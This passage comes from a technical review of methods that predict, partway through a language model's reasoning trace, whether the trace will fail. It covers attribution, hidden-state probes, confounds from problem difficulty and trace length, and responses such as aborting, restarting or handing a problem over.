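where constructive steps restate the problem or recall a definition, and evaluative steps verify something or state a conclusion. After eight constructive and two evaluative steps, R is 0.8. Six more evaluative steps bring it down to 0.5.

R stayed high until the model first reached the right answer, then fell sharply. Stopping soon after the fall cut token use by 20% to 50% on standard benchmarks, with little loss of accuracy. But the analysis behind this stopping rule included only traces that ended correctly. In Sourav and Balwani's first comparison, heavy checking and an early final answer were associated with failure. A fall in R may therefore mean either that the model has finished or that it has settled on a wrong answer too soon.

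*PRISM* (2026) describes some failures in which the model keeps returning to candidate answers and others in which it stops soon after the first candidate appears. A warning based only on repetition would miss the second kind.

Lee and colleagues found that doubt in a reasoning trace predicts failure on easy problems but not on hard ones. They measured how much more often a trace uses confident steps, such as drawing a conclusion, than reflective ones, such as backtracking. On problems that more than two-thirds of the models solved, this difference predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76. On problems that fewer than a third solved, the AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing. An alarm that treats reflection as a bad sign would therefore not help on hard problems, where failures are most common.

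### Why warnings transfer poorly between models

Differences in how models write can be larger than the difference between a right trace and a wrong one from the same model. Llama3-8B's failures and successes differed by 0.02 in transition entropy, while its failures differed from Qwen3-14B's successes by 0.27. A threshold set on one model could therefore flag almost every trace from another, or almost none.

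The same word can predict failure more strongly in one model than in another. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1's traces containing "guess" were right only 42% as often as its average trace. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 80%. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues chose words that lowered accuracy for both models, so their list gives little evidence of how well such words would predict failure in a third.

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, adjust for writing style in their detector, which compares ten attempts at the same problem. They argue that a model that questions itself may be confused if it usually writes tersely, but may just be explaining carefully if it writes long paragraphs. The detector therefore gives little or no weight to two of its three groups of text features when steps average around 28 words. It always uses the third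 group, which includes whether hedging increases over the trace.

Recognising the role of each reasoning step transfers between models more easily than interpreting those roles. Belkhiter and colleagues trained their classifier on one model's traces, and it labelled steps from two other models fairly well, scoring 0.76 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These scores measure agreement with labels from GPT-4o-mini, not with human judgement. An operator might be able to reuse the labelling tool on a new model, but would still need correct and incorrect traces from that model to learn which patterns precede failure.

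## Warnings from what the model relies on as it reasons

Attribution methods try to measure what a reasoning step depends on, which the step's wording doesn't show. In the tank example, a model could write a fluent sentence about the tap without using the number of minutes the tap was open. Li and colleagues point out that common signs of trouble, such as repeated phrases or frequent changes of approach, don't record how a step depends on earlier ones. Attribution methods are the least tested source of early warnings. Only one of the studies below, on questions about images, measured how well its signal predicts failure before the trace ends.

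### Attribution by ablation

One way to find out whether a model relied on part of its input is to hide that part and see whether the model becomes less likely to write what it wrote. Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, do this for vision-language models, which reason in text about an image. They divide the image into regions, such as objects or blocks of text, and define the effect of region k on the token at position t as

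Δₖ(t) = log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log p(yₜ | x without region k, y₍<t₎),

where x is the image and the question, yₜ is the token the model wrote, and y₍<t₎ is everything it had written before. To hide a region, they block all attention to it in every layer.

The same definition works for text. Suppose the model in the tank example gives the token "90" a probability of 0.90, and hiding the words "for 6 minutes" lowers this to 0.30. The effect of those words is log 0.90 − log 0.30, or 1.10. An effect near zero would suggest that the model didn't rely on them. The effect on a whole step is the sum of the effects on its tokens.

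The exact calculation is too slow for a live monitor because it reruns the model on each step for every region, and an image usually has 16 to 128 regions. The most accurate existing shortcuts took about 2 to 2.6 seconds per ten tokens on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

Kang and colleagues instead train an estimator on numbers the model has already computed. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. For each step and region, the researchers record the average attention from the step to the region in every head. These averages form a vector fₖ, and the estimated effect is w · fₖ, where w has one weight per head (1,152 for this model). To learn the weights, they measured the real effects of hiding 32 random combinations of regions in each of 2,000 examples. Training took about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. The trained estimator took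 only 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, but each new model needs its own weights.

The estimates accounted for about 65% of the variation in the real effects. Their rank correlation with the real effects was 0.72, compared with 0.40 for plain attention weights and 0.31 for random scores. Plain attention is therefore a poor guide to what the model relies on. (Random scores probably do better than zero because hiding more regions usually does more damage, whichever regions they are.)

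### Paths through an image

At each reasoning step, the estimated effects of all the regions form a *region-effect vector*, which traces a path as it changes from step to step. The path's length is the total distance the vector moves, and its *tortuosity* is that length divided by the straight-line distance from start to end.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chart has two regions, the legend and the bars. In one trace, the region-effect vector moves from (4, 0) to (4, 3) to (0, 3). The path length is 3 + 4 = 7 and the straight-line distance is 5, so the tortuosity is 7 / 5 = 1.4. In another trace, the model switches back and forth, and the vector moves from (4, 0) to (0, 3), back to (4, 0), then to (0, 3) again. The path length is 15 and the straight-line distance is still 5, so the tortuosity is 3.

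Kang and colleagues compared 1,500 successful and 1,500 failed traces from each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average tortuosity was 13.7 for successes and 25.4 for failures, and the other models showed similar gaps. The researchers think this is because successful traces soon settle on a consistent set of regions, while failing ones keep switching. But the two groups overlap heavily, with standard deviations of 12.0 and 26.1.

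Tortuosity predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.69 at 30% of the trace, but a live monitor cannot locate that point because the trace's final length is not yet known. The signal is moderate, and trace length may explain much of it. If two traces have the same start and end points and the same step size, the one with twice as many steps has twice the path length and twice the tortuosity. Path length and tortuosity were both about twice as high in Qwen3-VL-8B's failures as in its successes. Comparing right and wrong traces after the same number of steps would show whether tortuosity predicts failure independently of the number of steps.

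Kang and colleagues report a second early sign of failure. About 20% of the way through failing traces, the estimator's predictions begin to match the real ablation effects less well. A monitor would have to compute the real effects to notice the mismatch, which brings back much of the computation the estimator was meant to avoid. The estimator also learned only from traces that ended correctly, so it may just predict poorly on unfamiliar traces.

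The researchers then looked for different kinds of failure on POPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present in an image. They separated hallucinations, in which the model reported an object that was not there, from other wrong answers, which they call reasoning failures. Concentration measures how much the model's reliance is focused on a few regions.

| Outcome | Average tortuosity | Average concentration |
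|---|---|---|
| Success | 5.6 | 0.209 |
| Reasoning failure | 9.4 | 0.196 |
| Hallucination | 8.0 | 0.228 |

Kang and colleagues describe hallucination as *fixation*, in which the model relies on one wrong object throughout, and reasoning failure as *wandering*, in which it keeps switching between regions. Both kinds of failure had more tortuous paths than successes. The differences in concentration were small compared with the standard deviation within each group (0.054 to 0.059), so it could not reliably identify the kind of failure in a single trace.

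The evidence for fixation is also mixed. Across 2,000 image captions, those with more concentrated attribution tended to contain more invented objects (rank correlation 0.46). But when the same researchers analyze individual failures, they report that attribution often becomes diffuse during hallucinations, and they suggest using diffuseness as a warning. Someone building a monitor would not know whether to warn when concentration is high or low.

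### Relying less on the problem can be normal

A simpler monitor, based only on a fall in the model's attention to the relevant part of the image, would raise an alarm on most traces, whether the answer was right or wrong. In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) tested three vision-language models on three sets of 300 questions, and annotators marked the parts of each image needed for the answer. Attention to those parts fell over the course of the response in at least 83.5% of traces for every combination of model and question set. The average loss ranged from 53% to 91%.

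The difference between right and wrong traces depended on the task. On HallusionBench, which includes deliberately altered images, the model attended less to the image throughout wrong traces. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, it attended more to the image at first in wrong traces and less later. Raghu and Pandev found that a rule against confident answers given with little attention to the image helped on tasks that need the image throughout. When the system withheld 10% of its answers, the error rate among the rest fell by up to 1.9 percentage points. The rule made results worse on symbolic tasks, where the model can safely stop attending to the image. These tests used measurements from the whole response, so they don't show whether the rule would work before the response is finished.

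A model's reliance on a written question also changes over an ordinary trace. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) removed one sentence of the question or one reasoning step at a time and measured how much less likely each later step became. They tested four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. At each step, they compared the average effect of the question's sentences with the average effect of everything written so far, including the question.

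The question mattered most, relative to the earlier reasoning, at the start of the trace. Its importance fell as the model built on its own results, began to rise again 20% to 40% of the way through, and reached a second peak between 50% and 80%. This peak came later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model returns to the question to check its answer, but they have not tested this explanation.

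They also leave the comparison between right and wrong traces to future work, so their curves show what is typical but not what precedes failure. The curves do show that reliance on the question dips early in ordinary traces, so a fixed threshold would be a bad alarm.

A model can also stop using the original question because it has restated that question in its reasoning. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that three open reasoning models began 71% to 86% of their traces on GSM8K by restating the question. Inserting a restatement into failed traces raised accuracy by 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points for two reasoning models, but not for a model without reasoning training. If later steps draw on the restatement, hiding the original question may have little effect even though the model still uses the information in it.

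### Losing contact with earlier steps

A failing trace might instead show a change in how its steps depend on one another. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, measure this with gradients instead of ablation. For each pair of tokens, they compute

I(t, k) = average over heads of |A(t, k) × ∂Lₜ/∂A(t, k)|,

where A(t, k) is the attention that token t pays to the earlier token k, and Lₜ is minus the log-probability of token t. The score is high when the token attends strongly to an earlier one and a small change in that attention would alter its probability. The researchers rescale the scores for each token so that they sum to 1, then average them over all the token pairs in two steps. The result, *step saliency*, estimates how much one step depends on another.

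Xu and colleagues compared right and wrong traces for the same prompts, so differences in difficulty between problems can't explain what they found. Wrong traces showed two patterns:

- In *shallow lock-in*, the model's early layers rely mostly on the current step and its neighbours, and hardly use the question or the first steps. In right traces, these layers keep drawing on both.
- In *deep decay*, the late layers lose contact with earlier reasoning. This happens in right traces too, but faster in wrong ones, until the final summary depends mainly on itself and the last few steps.

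The researchers found these patterns in finished traces. They did not use them to forecast outcomes, and they report no AUROC or similar measure for individual traces. The calculation needs a separate gradient computation for every token, so they describe it as an offline diagnosis. Part of deep decay would also appear too late to warn of failure, because it concerns the summary the model writes after its reasoning. Shallow lock-in is the better candidate for a warning, since it could appear while the model is still reasoning.

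*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) measured how well attention heads predict failure and found AUROCs above 0.65 for some of them. However, it scored whole traces, and its method reads the heads' output vectors much as a hidden-state probe would.

Even a fast version of step saliency would miss some failures, because it checks whether information reaches later steps and can't detect that the information is wrong. In one competition problem about a rhombus, the model considered only a special case from the start and built consistently on that assumption. Each step drew properly on the earlier ones, so the saliency pattern looked healthy.

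Xu and colleagues also tried to repair the two patterns by adjusting the model's attention and hidden states as it wrote. A 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 54.9% to 66.7%. In 72% of the errors the repair corrected, the model had lost a premise or failed to carry forward an intermediate result, while 10% to 14% were conceptual mistakes. This is some evidence that lost information contributes to failures, although the researchers call the causal link suggestive. The method ran on every trace without first predicting which would fail, so the result is not evidence that the patterns can serve as a warning.

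### Attribution graphs for single steps

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) looks in more detail at how a model computes a step. The researchers replace parts of Llama-3.1-8B with *transcoders*, which are trained to approximate the original parts using only a few active features at a time. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication. For each reasoning step, the researchers then build an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens, and its links show how strongly each node influences another.

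They keep the nodes and links that account for most of the influence on the output, often 80%, and summarise the graph in a list of numbers, such as how many features are active and how densely they are connected. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the step is valid. The table compares the classifier with the best of ten other methods, which used token probabilities or hidden states.

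| Task | Best other method, AUROC | Graph classifier, AUROC | Valid steps flagged when 95% of invalid ones are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 37% |
| True-or-false logic | 0.59 | 0.76 | 79% |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.63 | 0.70 | 80% |

Logistic probes on the same steps' average hidden states scored only 0.53 to 0.56, so the graphs contained information that those probes did not capture. The classifier transferred poorly between tasks. It scored 0.57 on GSM8K after training on arithmetic, and 0.46 on the logic task, slightly worse than guessing, after training on GSM8K. Training on all three tasks together brought its GSM8K score back to 0.71.

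A step classifier can detect an invalid step, but that step may not lead to a wrong answer because the model may still recover. To turn the classifier's output into a forecast, a builder would need to know how often traces recover from the kind of error it has found. In a capability gap, where the model has almost no chance from the start, the classifier also has nothing to detect until the first error.

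False alarms also add up over a long trace. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of valid steps, and these errors are independent, 64% of flawless 20-step traces will contain at least one flag. Zhao and colleagues tested ordinary instruction-tuned models, not reasoning models, whose long traces would make this problem worse. They also say the method takes too much computation to serve as a practical checker.

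An attribution graph can offer a clue to the cause of an error. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too soon and ended with 105. The graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 to 14, multiplied the result by 7 and got the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

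These are two selected cases, but a single risk score from a probe would not have indicated either repair. The amount of compute attribution needs would also matter less if an operator used it only on traces already flagged by a signal that takes less compute.

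## Testing whether a warning adds to difficulty and length

A warning signal may reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than a fault in the attempt. Models fail hard problems more often and write more on them, so almost any quantity that varies with difficulty or length will predict failure to some degree. An operator could use such a forecast to send hard problems to a stronger model, but not to tell whether the current attempt is worse than another would be.

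### How a difficulty detector gets a high AUROC

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives a small example. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting the first right nine times and the second right once. A score rates every answer to the first question 1 and every answer to the second 0. These are all the pairs of a right answer and a wrong one:

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Pairs in the right order |
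|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Question 2 | 81 | 81 |
| Question 1 | Question 1 | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Question 2 | Question 2 | 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| Question 2 | Question 1 | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC over all 100 pairs is 0.90, but within each question it is 0.5. The paper therefore also computes the AUROC separately for each question that has both right and wrong answers, and averages the results. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) instead pools all same-question pairs, which gives evenly split questions more weight. With ten answers, a five–five split has 25 pairs and a nine–one split has nine.

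The ordinary AUROC is a weighted average of two parts,

AUROC = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_between,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same problem, and A_within and A_between are the AUROCs for same-problem and different-problem pairs. In the example, w is 0.18. In most experiments it is close to zero, and with one trace per problem it is exactly zero. Subhnil and colleagues sampled four traces for nearly every problem and tested their probe on about 30% of the traces. Fewer than one in 6,000 of the pairs behind its AUROC of 0.81 can have come from the same problem. That figure alone therefore shows almost nothing about whether the probe can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

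### Splitting the data by problem

As explained earlier, all traces of a problem must stay on the same side of the train-test split. Subhnil and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring this rule. When they split by trace, 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with a training trace, but the AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.814 and 0.809 to 0.817 for both models.

Splitting the data by problem instead of by trace did change another result. The researchers tested whether the probe fails to detect traces that became unrecoverable partway more often than near misses, and decided in advance to count only a difference above 8 percentage points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference after controls was 8.5 points when the data were split by trace and 3.7 points when they were split by problem. So leakage can reverse a conclusion even when the headline score looks unaffected.

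Splitting by problem does not remove the influence of difficulty, because a probe trained on some hard problems may recognise new ones.

### Comparing attempts at the same problem

Difficulty can't explain a difference between two attempts at the same problem. Yuan and colleagues sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's risk scores for right and wrong traces on the "mixed" problems, those with both. They report Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The last column converts d to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This conversion assumes that both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

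| Model | Mixed problems | Average risk, right traces | Average risk, wrong traces | d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.278 | 0.481 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.154 | 0.391 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.454 | 0.502 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.363 | 0.561 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | not reported | not reported | −0.30 | 0.42 |

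Across 200 separate problems, the Qwen2.5-3B probe had an AUROC of 0.956. Its much lower score here suggests that differences between problems account for a large part of that figure. The paper's text gives effects of 0.55 to 0.83, but its table lists 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B and no effect above 0.69.

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model in the study, the wrong traces had slightly lower risk scores than the right ones (p = 0.447). Yuan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that there were too few mixed problems to find an effect. If a probe ranked the right trace as safer in 65% of pairs, with one pair per problem, the 95% interval for 14 problems would run from about 40% to 90%. Narrowing it to ten points either side would take nearly 90 mixed problems. The result is therefore weak evidence that the probe fails on reasoning models, but the paper provides no evidence that the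 probe detects more than difficulty in these models.

Kirin has more data, from a looped model, which runs the same layers four times for every token. The probe, which read only the first 48 tokens, scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs. The pairs came from only 43 questions, and the 95% interval is 64% to 83%. Token confidence and facts about the question got 52% right. In cross-validation on all 237 available pairs, the probe got 71% right. So on these logic questions, the signal includes something besides difficulty.

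The probe may be detecting haste. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion earlier than the right one, though nearly always after the 48 tokens the probe read. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the other 52 pairs. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so the finding needs to be confirmed on new data. A monitor might not need hidden states to detect haste, since a classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly.

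The within-question result also did not clearly extend to other settings. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on GSM8K (interval 45% to 61%) and 57% of 102 pairs from another version of the model (46% to 67%), and both intervals include the 50% expected by chance.

Same-problem comparisons also leave out problems that the model always fails. More than half of the wrong traces that Subhnil and colleagues studied were capability gaps, and few of those would have a correct attempt to compare with. For such traces, it is correct and useful to predict that the problem is too hard for the model. A builder therefore needs a score across problems to see how well the signal predicts failure overall, and a score within problems to see whether it could help choose between attempts.

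### Adding difficulty, length and text to the baseline

Another test is to give a classifier every simple feature that might predict failure, then add the hidden states and measure how much the AUROC rises. Kirin's results show how much this rise depends on the baseline.

| Questions | Baseline information | Baseline AUROC | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain over baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
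| 599 questions | Token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| 1,164 harder questions | Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| The same 1,164 | Token confidence and six facts about the question | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

The six facts are the length of the prompt, the number of rule applications the proof needs, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option is correct. A live monitor would not have the last fact, but Kirin included it because the hidden states already contain information about it after 48 tokens.

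With these facts in the baseline, the gain falls to about a third of its previous size, and the interval includes zero. The estimate is also fragile, because only 59 of the 735 test answers were wrong. Kirin repeated the analysis with 31 ways of breaking ties when assigning questions to cross-validation groups, a choice that should not matter. The interval excluded zero in 16 of the 31 repeats.

The table also reflects a mistake that other builders could easily make. Adding the baseline to the hidden states changes nothing in the first two rows because Kirin compressed 24,576 hidden-state numbers and a few simple features together, which left the simple features with almost no weight. For the last row, he compressed only the hidden states and added the simple features afterwards. Part of the difference between the rows may come from this change of method.

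A weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. David compared his probe with a classifier that used token entropy and prefix length, which scored at most 0.59 after eight tokens, more than 0.21 below the probe. But prefixes cut at the same token count all have the same length, so length could not help the classifier. The baseline also left out the difficulty label, which would have scored about 0.77 on its own.

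The choice of classifier also matters. Subhnil and colleagues gave the same eleven text features to two kinds of classifier and required the probe to beat the better one by 0.05.

| | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features, boosted decision trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Probe after removing length, difficulty and three other variables | 0.729 | 0.722 |

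The probe would have passed at both model sizes if the comparison had been with logistic regression, but it failed at both against the decision trees, which can combine features in more complicated ways.

The last row shows how well the probe ranks traces after the researchers subtract what five variables predict: trace length, difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer is a number. About three-quarters of the probe's advantage over guessing remains. Adding its score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the probe does add information, though not much.

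These figures come from the end of the trace, when it is too late for a warning to help much. When choosing which layers to read, Subhnil and colleagues also measured the AUROC in the middle of the trace, separately for each level of difficulty. The averages were 0.72 and 0.71. These are better guides to what a live monitor could achieve, although the choice of layers may have raised them slightly.

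Reporting results separately for each level of difficulty can also show where a signal stops working. For example, Lee and colleagues found that the balance of confident and reflective steps predicted success on easy problems but not on hard ones.

### Which failures the probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues' probe missed many of the traces that a timely warning could have saved (see the section on hidden states). A wrong trace counts as missed if the probe still gave it at least a 50% chance of success at the final step. The probe missed traces that failed because of capability gaps about as often as those that became unrecoverable partway.

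| Type of wrong trace | Missed, 4 billion parameters | Missed, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Unrecoverable partway | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The rates are high partly because the models usually succeed. Only 17% of the larger model's traces were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe will rarely put the chance of success below 50%.

Differences in difficulty don't fully explain why the probe misses traces that became unrecoverable partway more often than near misses. Among the larger model's wrong traces that started with a best reachable value above 0.75, the probe missed 82% of those that became unrecoverable and 48% of near misses. But the pattern depends on the probe's training. A second probe, trained partly on rollout rates, used the same hidden states and tended to give near misses a higher chance of success than traces that became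 unrecoverable. The two training procedures also differed in several other ways, so the difference in labels may not be the only cause.

Subhnil and colleagues also tested whether probes could find the unrecoverable step in a finished trace. They compared them with a *length rule*,

predicted step = f × (L − 1), rounded to a whole number,

where L is the number of steps in the trace and f is a constant fitted on other problems. With f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15 of a 21-step trace, whatever the trace contains.

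On 2,289 test traces from the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the labelled step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained to find that step averaged 46.3%, and none of its ten training runs beat the rule. For the larger model, the only probe tested scored 42.9%, against 50.3% for the rule. Averaging the predictions of five of the smaller model's probes gave a gain of 2.6 percentage points (interval 0.2 to 5.0), but only under one of two training settings.

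A step's position in the trace largely explains another result that seemed to favor the warning. The larger model's predicted chance of success was 0.035 lower at the unrecoverable step than at other steps in the same trace, but the difference shrank to 0.005 when the comparison was limited to steps at similar positions. For the smaller model, no detectable drop remained in this comparison.

The probes might do better than these tests suggest, for two reasons. First, the step labels come from 4 to 16 rollouts at every second step, which makes them so noisy that the highest score a perfect probe could reach is unknown. Second, Subhnil and colleagues found that padding in the software had shifted each hidden-state reading earlier by up to 512 tokens, so for about half of the traces the reading meant for the final step came from an earlier step. They did not repeat the tests with corrected positions,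 but they think the label noise is the more important limit.

### Why results "at 30% of the trace" overstate live use

A live monitor can't read a trace at a given percentage of its length, because the final length is still unknown. Reading traces at such points can also reveal the outcome.

For example, a monitor could score the ten invented traces in the first section by token count alone, treating a higher count as riskier. At 30% of each trace, it would have counted 300 tokens for trace A, which fails, and 120 for trace J, which succeeds. It would rank 23 of the 24 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.96, better than the original monitor's 0.83. If it read every trace at token 300 instead, all the counts would be equal and the AUROC would be 0.5. The 0.96 came entirely from the final lengths, which the experimenter used to choose where to read each trace.

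A probe could benefit from the same leak if hidden states reflect how far along a trace is. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (*Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, 2026) trained probes to predict which tenth of the trace a token came from. On three open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, they were right 13% to 25% of the time.

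Such estimates are too rough for a live monitor to identify the 30% point. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained models to report their own progress as they reasoned. On mathematics, the best one was off by 16 percentage points on average, so a model that reported 30% could easily have been at 14% or 46%. Some error is unavoidable because the same prefix can lead to endings of different lengths. Across eight continuations of each prefix, this variation accounted for an average of 3 to 7 points of error, depending on the model.

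Medical researchers have described similar problems. *Temporal bias in case-control design* considers a model that distinguishes people six months before a heart attack from healthy people. If their risk was equally high throughout the year before the attack, the model would give the same "six-month" warning much too early. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises evaluations that, for patients who develop sepsis, use the highest score from a window before it begins, but for everyone else use scores from the whole hospital stay. This discards false alarms that patients with sepsis triggered before the window. Patients without sepsis also tend to have shorter stays, and so fewer chances to trigger a false alarm, just as successful traces are often shorter.

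Reading every trace at the same token count avoids the leak, but the set of traces still running changes as that count increases. Suppose 100 traces come from easy problems, of which 90 will succeed, and 100 from hard problems, of which 30 will succeed. At the start, a score based only on difficulty has an AUROC of 0.81. By token 2,000, 90 of the easy traces have finished, and of the ten left, nine will succeed and one will fail. All the hard traces are still running. The same score now has an AUROC of 0.61.

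David found this selection effect in his data. The number of traces fell from 1,500 at token 4 to 566 at token 512, and beyond token 256 most of those left were failures on hard problems. His probe's performance declined over the same range, but its accuracy stayed nearly constant within the easy group and within the hard group, so he attributes the decline to the changing mix of problems. A builder can separate the two effects by following one fixed set of long traces through all the checkpoints, and by reporting how many traces remain at each checkpoint and how many of those fail.

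### Predicting success before the model has the answer

An early probe might also score well because the model has already worked out the answer, in which case the probe is checking that answer rather than forecasting. Garcia (2026) tested how early models have the answer in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Two ordinary instruction-tuned models wrote solutions to 200 GSM8K problems, and Garcia cut each solution off after every step and asked the model for its final answer immediately.

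| Cut after | Qwen2.5-3B, right answers | Qwen2.5-7B, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Step 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Step 2 | 14% | 8% |
| Step 3 | 27% | 14% |
| Full solution | 56% | 49% |

After the first step, the smaller model could give the right answer to only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved (interval 1.4% to 8.8%). The figure for the larger model was 4.1%. Each percentage represents about four problems, but neither interval extends above 10%. Supplying the first step of a correct solution made little difference. In a separate test on 100 problems, the smaller model answered 5% correctly when given that step, compared with 99% when given the whole solution.

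Yuan and colleagues' first-step probe had an AUROC of 0.787 on the same 3-billion-parameter model. The two results suggest that a probe can predict success well before the model can state the answer. The comparison is indirect, because the probe's problems came from MATH, which is harder than GSM8K. A model may also have partial information about an answer before it can produce it, especially when there are only a few options, as in Kirin's logic questions.

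A builder can check this directly by applying Garcia's method at the same checkpoint as the probe. If the probe still separates future successes from failures among traces whose immediate answer is wrong, it is detecting more than whether the model already has the right answer.

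## What can be done after a warning, and what acting early gains

A warning is only useful if the operator has a better option than letting the trace finish. The operator can stop the attempt, restart it, resample from an earlier point, prompt the model to use a different method, edit its hidden states, or pass the problem to a stronger model or a person. The best choice depends on why the trace is failing, which the operator can't tell from a risk score alone.

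### Matching the response to the failure

| Response | Failure it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | A capability gap, or a trace about to run out of tokens | Loses flagged traces that would have succeeded |
| Restart from the problem | A slip the model doesn't usually make | Repeats a mistake the model makes every time |
| Resample from an earlier point | A wrong turn after a sound start | The operator has to find where the sound part ends |
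| Change the method by prompt | A known error of approach | May spoil problems the old method would have solved |
| Edit hidden states | Useful information that the model has but doesn't use | Needs access to the model's internals and can damage its output |
| Stronger model or a person | A capability gap | Higher cost per problem |

Of the ten invented traces in the first section, the monitor flagged A, B, C and D at token 300, and only C would have succeeded. Aborting all four saves 2,700 of 7,850 tokens but lowers the number of right answers from six to five. Restarting each of them once raises the expected number above six only if a fresh attempt succeeds more than 25% of the time, because one in four flagged traces would have succeeded anyway. If a fresh attempt succeeds 60% of the time, the expected total is 7.4. If it succeeds 10% of the time, the total is 5.4, which is worse than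 ignoring the warnings. Giving the four problems to a stronger model that solves 80% of such problems would bring the total to 8.2.

A monitor that mostly detects difficulty is therefore more useful for deciding when to hand a problem over than when to restart it. The gain from restarting will vary greatly with the model and the problems, judging by the failures that Subhnil et al. and Islah et al. studied.

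### Aborting runs that look hopeless

The best evidence on aborting comes from a study of agents, which used larger models than most work on reasoning traces. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by four commercial models and the open model Qwen3-235B. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require searching for information, software repairs, and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run and, after every turn, asked the same model how much more it would need to spend to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. A simulated rule stopped the run the first time the model declared the task impossible.

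| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | Checkpoints in successful runs wrongly judged impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The rule lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Whether it is worth using depends on how much the operator values a success compared with the tokens saved.

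The real savings would be smaller, because the table leaves out the tokens used by the extra question after every turn. Savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero on the search questions, where runs usually ended before an alarm could fire. The warehouse task has no natural point of success or failure, so the researchers set targets that half of the runs could reach. An operator whose agents fail less often would save less.

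The alarms also tended to come late. In runs that would fail, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this share fell sharply only in the last fifth. Such late alarms are hard to reconcile with savings of up to 64%, unless most of the saved tokens came from a few long runs that stopped early.

### Restarting and choosing between attempts

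Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, trained small, single-layer models to signal their own mistakes. The models learned to find paths through graphs, reach a target number by arithmetic, and solve mazes. For each correct solution in the training data, the researchers usually added an example with a valid beginning, one invalid step and a special abort token. They trained the models to produce the abort token but not the invalid step before it. After training, a program discarded any attempt containing the token and restarted from the original problem, up to 100 times on the graph and arithmetic tasks.

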